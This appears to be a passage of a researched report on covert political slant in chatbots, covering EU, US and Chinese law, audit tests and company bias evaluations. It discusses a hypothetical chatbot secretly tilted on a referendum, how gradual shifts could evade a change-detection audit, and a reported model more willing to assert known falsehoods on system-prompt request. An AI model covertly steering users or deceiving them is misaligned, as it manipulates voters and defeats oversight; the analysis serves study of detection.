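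The case most likely fails on the harm requirement. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and being misled about a road charge is not obviously any of these. Under the guidelines, wider harm to society can add to these harms, and the number of people affected matters, but the effect on individuals must also be material and significant. Harm to third parties counts, so a prosecutor could argue that a "no" vote would leave people breathing dirtier air. The prosecutor would then have to show that the slanted answers changed votes, that those votes changed the result, and that the result made somebody ill.

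The Commission adds that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, which could take a broader view of harm to democracy. If a chatbot made false claims, the technique would be easier to prove, especially because the Commission treats elections as a sensitive context in which a provider has less excuse for errors. Harm would still be difficult to prove.

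### Systems intended to influence votes

The AI Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or referendums as "high-risk". These systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check training data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place a system in the high-risk category only if it is directed towards influencing votes. Being capable of influencing them is not enough, but the system does not have to succeed. The category includes a chatbot that a party builds to win support for its candidate and an app that uses AI to match voters with parties. A tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review falls outside it, because the tool only helps to prepare campaign material.

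The company in the referendum case intended to influence votes. However, the law defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and a company with a secret aim will describe its product as a general assistant. Perversely, a company that secretly biases an ordinary chatbot can therefore argue that it has none of the duties for high-risk systems that a party must meet when it openly offers a campaign chatbot.

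The draft may offer a way around this. It excludes general-purpose chatbots from the category if they have sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or giving only neutral facts about an election. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as high-risk even if nobody sold it as a campaign tool, but criticizes the draft for burying this point and leaving its reach unclear. On that reading, the tilted chatbot would be in the category. The Commission is due to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Because of the postponement, the duties will not apply to a referendum held before December 2027.

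### General-purpose models

Separate duties apply to the models that chatbots run on. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) explain in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* that providers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can do this. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The code's description of manipulation includes strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations, particularly where people can't reasonably detect the influence. That sounds much like the referendum case.

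But the AI Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model doesn't need advanced capabilities to slant an answer, for example by mentioning clean air last. A company could also test its model honestly for persuasiveness and add the slant afterwards. The code relies heavily on companies to supervise themselves. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must assign specific people to oversee, own, monitor and check risks, and management must ensure these people have enough resources. This could stop a rogue employee from changing the model, but it would be much less effective if managers had ordered the change.

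The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, can demand documents and test models itself. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded the Office's enforcement role. The Office could therefore investigate the company, but only if someone first gave it a reason to.

### Platforms and political advertising

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. These services must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from their own algorithms. Kuenzler and Schmid explain that the law applies to language models when they are part of a covered service, as Grok is on X. A separate chatbot app falls under the strictest rules only if the Commission classifies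 the app or its search function as a platform or search engine and designates it.

For a covered service, this law is more useful than Article 5 because authorities don't have to prove that the slant harmed anyone. They can ask whether the company assessed the risk of slanted answers and took reasonable steps against it. The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation in November on draft guidelines that would update its advice on elections and focus on generative AI. The law requires companies to manage risks but does not forbid them to favour one side.

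The political advertising regulation comes closest to addressing the secrecy. It covers messages designed to influence a referendum, including ones an organisation produces itself without paying anyone. Political advertisements must carry a label and identify their sponsor. Advertisers who target people online must have those people's explicit consent, explain how the targeting works and state whether they used AI. If a slanted answer counts as political advertising, the company breaks the law by not labelling it, whatever its effect on voters. The company would argue that a reply to a user's question is not an advertisement, and a court might well agree.

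Transparency duties under the AI Act, including rules on telling people that they are dealing with an AI, have applied since August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The tilted chatbot could identify itself as an AI in every conversation without revealing its slant. Kuenzler and Schmid conclude that the EU designed none of its rules for the possibility that language models would affect people's political opinions and votes. They recommend paying more attention to competition between providers and to how companies design their products.

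### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has no general law against political slant in chatbots. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under later guidance that Free Systems quotes, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

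These rules apply only to government purchases, so the company can tilt the chatbot it offers to the public without breaking them. If it sold the same version to a federal agency under a contract with these terms, it would breach the contract, because it added the slant deliberately and hid it. Disclosure could have prevented the breach, since the order lets companies meet the neutrality requirement by publishing system prompts, specifications or test results. The wording does not cover a slant that developed by accident.

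The exception for user requests makes sense when a user asks for the conservative case against a policy. It is harder to apply when the model infers what the user wants. Free Systems gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks what to think about restricting gender-affirming care for minors. The chatbot fits its answer to views in her chat history without telling her. The company could claim that she prompted the slant, although she never asked for it and may not know about it.

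Free Systems proposes letting users choose from a menu of labelled perspectives instead. The essay cites research in which Democrats preferred more left-wing answers and Republicans more right-wing ones, but both groups liked neutral answers most. A chatbot that guesses a user's politics may therefore give her answers she wouldn't have chosen. But somebody would have to write each perspective fairly, and most users might never open the menu.

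### The free-speech argument

An American law that banned slanted answers for everyone would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably protects text that people create with language models, but does not give the models their own speech rights.

The company's best argument is that choosing what goes into an answer is a form of editing. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), it struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending money to influence certain referendums. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court reasoned that social media companies make editorial choices when they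 curate posts, and that a government may not interfere just because it thinks the result is biased.

Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot's answer reaches the user without anyone at the company reading it first. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves decisions about content to an AI. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbot's output was speech.

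This objection applies most strongly to accidental slants. A company that deliberately tunes its chatbot to oppose a road charge has a message and has chosen how to deliver it. The First Amendment may therefore protect deliberate steering, which critics fear most, more than it protects accidental slants.

Authorities have more freedom to act against false advertising. If the company had promoted its chatbot as neutral, American consumer-protection agencies could argue that it had misled customers. EU authorities could make a similar case under consumer law, which, as the European Commission points out, doesn't have the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. But these laws protect people's decisions as customers, not as voters, and a company that never promised neutrality would face little legal risk under them.

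### China's rules on political content

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by methods such as further training, and report it to the authorities. The law therefore sometimes requires providers to adjust a model's political output after its initial training.

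A technical standard from 2024 sets tests for these duties. Companies must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those the testers pick. They must also write at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. A company therefore cannot comply by having its model avoid politics altogether. The reported demands on companies, described earlier, are much larger.

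China holds no national referendums, so the closest equivalent to the referendum case is a public consultation on a draft law. Chinese rules from 2022 forbid companies to use algorithms, including those that generate content, to influence online opinion by interfering with how information appears. As written, the rules ban the hidden tilt more clearly than any European or American law does, and they don't require proof that it harmed anyone.

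The rules can protect users from steering by companies but not by the state, because the government decides which slants break the rules and which follow its guidance. A company would risk punishment for tilting its chatbot against a policy the government supported, but probably not for tilting it in favour.

### Intent and small effects

The European high-risk category and the American guidance both require intent, so neither would clearly cover a leaning that developed by accident, as in the earlier example of raters who favoured answers showing concern for the badly off. Article 5 can apply without intent, and the Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from human feedback without anyone planning it. But the Commission excuses incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

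Regulators who can demand a company's internal records can prove intent more easily than outside researchers can, but they need to know what to ask for. A company could also give an innocent reason for a deliberate change, such as wanting its answers to cover practical costs first.

Small effects are also hard to prove in individual cases. In the earlier estimate, a 3-point shift among 200,000 users that lasted until polling day changed 6,000 votes, which could decide a close referendum. Yet the chance that the tilt changed any particular user's vote is only 3 per cent, so no user could show that it probably changed theirs. A law that covers only serious harm to individuals will therefore apply to very few cases, even when harm to the electorate is almost certain. Rules on political advertising avoid this problem because they require sponsors to identify themselves, whether or not the advertisement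 changes anyone's mind.

Legislators can write rules for AI that don't depend on intent or on proving harm to each victim. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

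A similar rule on political slant could cover the referendum case, because anyone could reproduce the slant by asking the chatbot the same question many times. But it is much harder for people to agree on whether an answer about a road charge is fair than on whether a picture shows a naked person.

### When the state defines neutrality

A law against slanted answers requires someone to decide what counts as neutral, and a government that makes that decision gains a way to steer the answers itself. The American order, for example, describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. The administration that wrote the order could therefore consider a model biased for summarising research on racial discrimination, even if the next administration considered the summary accurate.

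Officials can also use existing laws in this way. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from four technology companies after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might deceive consumers. The ranking was a matter of opinion, and Bailey belonged to Trump's party.

The European approach carries a milder version of the same risk. Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot can stay out of the high-risk category by refusing to give voting advice or by sticking to neutral facts. Companies may therefore prefer to have their chatbots refuse questions and link to official websites, although the *BallotBot* experiment suggests that a well-designed chatbot can help voters understand a ballot measure. The Commission might also have a stake in the result of a vote, as in a referendum on an EU treaty,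 where it would be enforcing rules on political influence while supporting one side.

Supporters of the American order can reply that the government, like any customer, may decide what to buy. This is a good defence of rules for software that drafts an agency's letters. It is weaker if a company finds it cheaper to build one model for everyone, because the government's conditions then affect what the public reads. Companies can disclose a slant instead of removing it, which reduces the pressure to change the shared model. But the order also lets agencies charge a company the cost of shutting down a system that breaks the rules, which gives companies a reason to avoid anything officials might dislike.

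Without rules, companies that nobody elected keep the power to steer users, but governments wouldn't necessarily use that power better. Users can leave a company whose chatbot they distrust, whereas a biased legal standard could push every chatbot in the same direction and make the shared errors described earlier more likely. Courts and independent regulators can reduce this risk, but they need a standard clear enough to apply to both sides.

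The strongest reply is that the law could require companies to disclose any deliberate attempt to favour one side, and otherwise leave them free to be as partisan as they like. The company in the referendum case would then be at fault for hiding what it did, and no official would have to decide how prominently an answer should mention clean air.

American courts could block even a disclosure law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A disclosure law would also miss accidental slants, and someone would have to decide which instructions are political. A company could disclose every instruction it considered political and still leave out one like Grok's guideline on "mainstream narratives".

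## Detecting and limiting political steering

Outsiders can look for a slant that a company hasn't disclosed by asking its chatbot the same questions every week and checking whether the answers change. But a chatbot's wording varies even when the company has changed nothing, so auditors need a way to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

### A test for changed answers

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapt a test that other researchers had developed to find out whether somebody has copied a company's secret system prompt. An auditor puts a few open questions on a sensitive topic to the chatbot, several times each, and later repeats the exercise with the same questions. Software converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The auditor averages the embeddings in each batch and measures how well the two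 averages match:

$$s=\frac{\mu_1\cdot\mu_2}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of the earlier and later answers, and $s$ is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. To test whether a score is suspiciously low, the auditor repeatedly pools the earlier and later answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates the score. If nothing has changed, the real batches should match about as well as the random ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score as low as the real batches or lower. If 12 shuffles in 1,000 do so, the p-value is 0.012, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor gets an alert.

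Kröger and Barkett tried this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by changing the system prompt between batches. Some prompts gave the model a religious worldview. Others made it quietly sympathetic to a political scandal story or conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, while the questions covered general subjects like inequality and schools. A third experiment used Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten to favour conservative Christian values. The table gives totals across all models in each experiment.

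| Change to the system prompt | Changes detected | False alarms when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Religious worldview | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Scandal or conspiracy theory | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Rewritten Grok 4 prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These results are less impressive than they look. The no-change comparisons used identical prompts, so the experiments don't measure how often a harmless edit would be flagged. That would probably happen quite often, since Kröger and Barkett cite earlier work in which even typing errors in a system prompt produced detectable shifts. Many of the conspiracy prompts also told the model to be delicate or subtle, so the test may have detected the change in tone more than the change in politics. All 37 detections in the Grok experiment involve the same rewritten prompt.

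An alert shows that something has changed, but somebody still has to read the answers to find out what. A new model, a safety fix or new search results could each cause one. An auditor who checks 100 topics every week at the 0.05 threshold should also expect about five false alarms a week, even if the company never changes the chatbot. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more small tilts.

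The test can't detect a slant that was there from the start, because the first batch of answers already contains it. It could easily miss a stance that training has tied to one concept if none of the questions relates to that concept. A company could also avoid detection by shifting the answers gradually if the auditor always compares this week with last week, so it is safer to keep the first batch as a fixed reference. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts. In principle, the method should also detect fine-tuning or new retrieval sources, since it uses only the answers, but they leave testing this to later work.

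### Keeping a record

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, want researchers to question the main models daily or weekly on many topics and store the answers. They compare this to the long-running surveys that economists and education researchers use. Researchers can't find out after an election what a chatbot would have told voters before it, so without stored answers, anyone who suspects that the chatbot affected the vote has nothing to study.

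Metaxa and Engler's system, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025, it recorded a possible rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on content related to Israel. A month later, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, and the rate returned to normal within a week. An annual audit could easily miss such a short rise. Metaxa and Engler say these changes may reflect company decisions, but they can't prove it.

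The work is expensive because researchers have to ask each question many times. Metaxa and Engler found that they needed to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. Even then, a single question can reveal only large changes. If a model refuses it 30 per cent of the time, 20 tries could easily produce anything from two refusals to ten. To detect smaller changes, researchers have to combine many questions on the same subject. Asking one question on each of 300 topics, 20 times a week, produces 312,000 answers a year for one model in one language.

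Monitoring with blank accounts also misses personalised answers. To capture them, Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the 2026 midterms (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The researchers used the difference between the two memory-off answers to measure ordinary variation. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale without being told whether it was personalised.

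Turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Personalised answers also differed in slant from ordinary ones by roughly a tenth of a point more, on the seven-point scale, than ordinary answers differed from each other. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The results are preliminary and the effect is small, but they provide evidence from a real product, which the earlier experiments on personalisation lacked.

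### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

AI companies have better access to their models than any outsider. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of political bias, but they also have a stake in the results. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for bias in the wording and coverage of a model's answers. It lists five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 model grades the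 answers from 0 (no bias) to 1.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias. Charged questions, especially those with a liberal slant, produced the most bias. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. That figure covers answers on every subject, including recipes and code. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, up to 1 per cent of the political answers could be biased.

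Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company tests whether Claude treats opposing political requests alike. The model being tested gets 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for a Democratic health policy and another to argue for a Republican one. A Claude model then checks whether the two replies are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. It separately records refusals and whether the replies acknowledge opposing views.

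In a November 2025 comparison, the scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the Claude models had instructions to be even-handed in their system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Newer Claude models score about the same or slightly higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user.

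### What the company tests miss

A model can pass Anthropic's test and still have a slant. For example, it might write equally good essays for and against a congestion charge but start with the cost to commuters whenever someone asks what the charge would do. Most of the test's paired prompts would not reveal this, because each is a request for only one side. OpenAI's test is better at detecting this because it includes neutral questions and penalises lopsided coverage.

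Both companies use language models as graders. Anthropic's grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of even-handedness ratings, compared with 85 per cent agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. The grading is therefore consistent, but two models that make the same mistakes would also agree. Some of these mistakes can be quite basic. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

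OpenAI left out answers that use web search, although choosing sources is an easy way to slant an answer. Anthropic tested single replies rather than conversations. Both concentrated on American politics. Neither test covers what businesses do with the models, and Anthropic explicitly lets customers who build on Claude give it their own political perspective, so a high default score is weak evidence of how such products behave. The September system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

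Outside tests are less reassuring, partly because they use different questions. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers.

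OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested the developer interface, not ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable for ordinary users, and the test has the usual weakness of forced choices, but developers build products on that interface. According to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the study, the consumer apps at first refused to choose, but Parikh later got them to choose with simple prompts, and their choices largely matched the earlier ones.

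A Swedish team gave six models more ordinary work, such as writing opinion pieces and social media posts on 107 issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that about 148,000 texts showed no clear preference for any party in parliament. GPT was mostly neutral, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. This doesn't contradict Convovo's result, because a model can write balanced texts and still lean towards one party when forced to choose. The Swedish political centre also differs from the American one, so answers that look centrist in Stockholm could look left-wing in Texas.

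Another option is to ask users. In research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw popular models as left-leaning, and a small change of prompt produced answers that more of them trusted. User ratings avoid the problem of one AI grading another. But an answer can seem fair because it leaves out an unwelcome fact, and a company that trained on such ratings could end up rewarding such omissions.

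### Five ideas of a fair answer

These tests disagree partly because people want different things from a political answer. Metaxa and Engler report that OpenAI's stated goal is objectivity and Anthropic's is even-handedness, while Meta says it wants its models to explain both sides of a dispute. Google first restricted Gemini's answers about elections and later moved towards giving both sides.

Suppose a city has tried a congestion charge for six months. Reliable measurements show that traffic fell by a fifth, but campaigners against the charge insist that the trial made no difference. A resident asks a chatbot whether the city should keep the charge.

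| Aim | Answer |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Describes the charge and the decision in plain terms and doesn't recommend either side |
| Balance | Gives both campaigns equal space, including the claim that the trial made no difference |
| Accuracy | Says that traffic fell by a fifth and that the campaign's claim is wrong |
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the vote and links to the city's official leaflet |
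| Bias chosen by the user | Makes the case against the charge, because the resident picked a perspective labelled "drivers first" |

The balanced answer would score well on a test that rewards opposing perspectives, but it would inform the resident less well than the accurate one. The accurate answer will look biased to anyone who believes the campaign. Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality serves the public well, because they think misinformation is more widespread on the American right. Many conservatives would reject that premise, and a company that adopted it would have trouble convincing them that its model was fair.

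Refusing to answer avoids taking sides, but it is useless to someone who has to vote on Thursday, and both companies consider unjustified refusals a fault. The chosen bias respects the resident's wishes if she really chose it and can switch it off.

The most defensible default combines two of these aims. The chatbot should report the trial's findings accurately, whichever perspective the resident has chosen, and be balanced about whether less traffic is worth the burden on drivers. People will still disagree, because somebody has to decide which facts are settled, and that is much harder for immigration or crime than for traffic counts.

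### Safeguards and who could enforce them

Publishing system prompts is easy and exposes the quickest way of steering a model. The New York Times could test how Grok's politics changed in July 2025 only because xAI had published dated versions of its prompt. But outsiders can't learn about a model's training, retrieval or stored memories from a published prompt, and a company can leave out the version that matters. Kröger and Barkett wanted to study the edit behind Grok's "white genocide" answers but couldn't, because xAI never released it.

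Auditors could check whether a published prompt is the real one by running the same model with that prompt and using Kröger and Barkett's test, which had a similar original purpose, to compare its answers with the public chatbot's. They would need access to the same model, and a filter or search tool in the public product could also cause a mismatch. Government customers can demand prompts in their contracts. For everyone else, legislators would have to require publication, and the rule would need to cover deployers as well as model developers.

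Changes to the weights need a different kind of disclosure. A useful log would give the date of each update, the instructions to annotators, a description of the new training examples and the results of political tests before and after. It would also make monitoring much more informative, because an auditor who gets an alert could check whether the company had announced a change that week. Metaxa and Engler write that many companies already announce changes to their models but could always fine-tune them without saying so, and they cite a Stanford index that shows transparency declining. Outsiders can notice that an entry seems to be missing, but only a regulator with the power to inspect internal records, such as the EU's AI Office, could establish what the company did.

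With enough access, outside researchers could in principle examine every layer, but they need internal data to find the cause of a slant, and companies currently decide who gets it. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was working with three outside organisations on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. Invited reviews are better than none, but a company intent on steering its users would not invite reviewers. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect auditors from lawsuits, since some social media companies have taken researchers to court. This protection matters most for tests that a company does not want done. Metaxa and Engler also ask AI companies to offer cheaper access for research.

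Competition can limit steering only if users notice a slant, and it doesn't target any particular mechanism. Monitoring projects could help users notice by publishing comparisons. In Convovo's test, Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10 per cent of races, so voters have a choice of models. But a choice between two opposite slants may only sort people by party. Regulators can't order companies to differ in useful ways, though competition authorities could make switching easier, for example by requiring companies to let users take their stored conversations with them.

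Public participation gives people outside the company a say in the values behind post-training, which the other safeguards mostly leave to the company. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that alignment now gives a few institutions control over which views a model repeats, and that the people affected should help decide. Several projects have tried to collect their opinions. In one, about 1,000 Americans helped write an alternative set of principles for Anthropic's models. It overlapped little with the company's own set, and Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in later models.

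Peter and Devlin call this kind of participation consultative, because people contribute opinions but have no say in the final model. They also warn that hiring more diverse annotators may not help much, since annotators tend to give the answers they think the client wants. A vote on principles can also hide disagreement. If 60 per cent of participants want a chatbot to stress individual responsibility, writing that into one model for everyone overrules the other 40 per cent.

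Peter and Devlin would rather set values for particular uses and communities, for example in a chatbot that helps people compare parties before an election. That is more realistic than asking the whole world to agree on one model. An election authority could commission such a tool and launch it only if a randomly chosen panel of citizens approved its instructions and sources. The public currently has no such veto over commercial chatbots. Even if a provider adopted the public's principles in full, a business that licensed the model could add a system prompt that overrode many of them.
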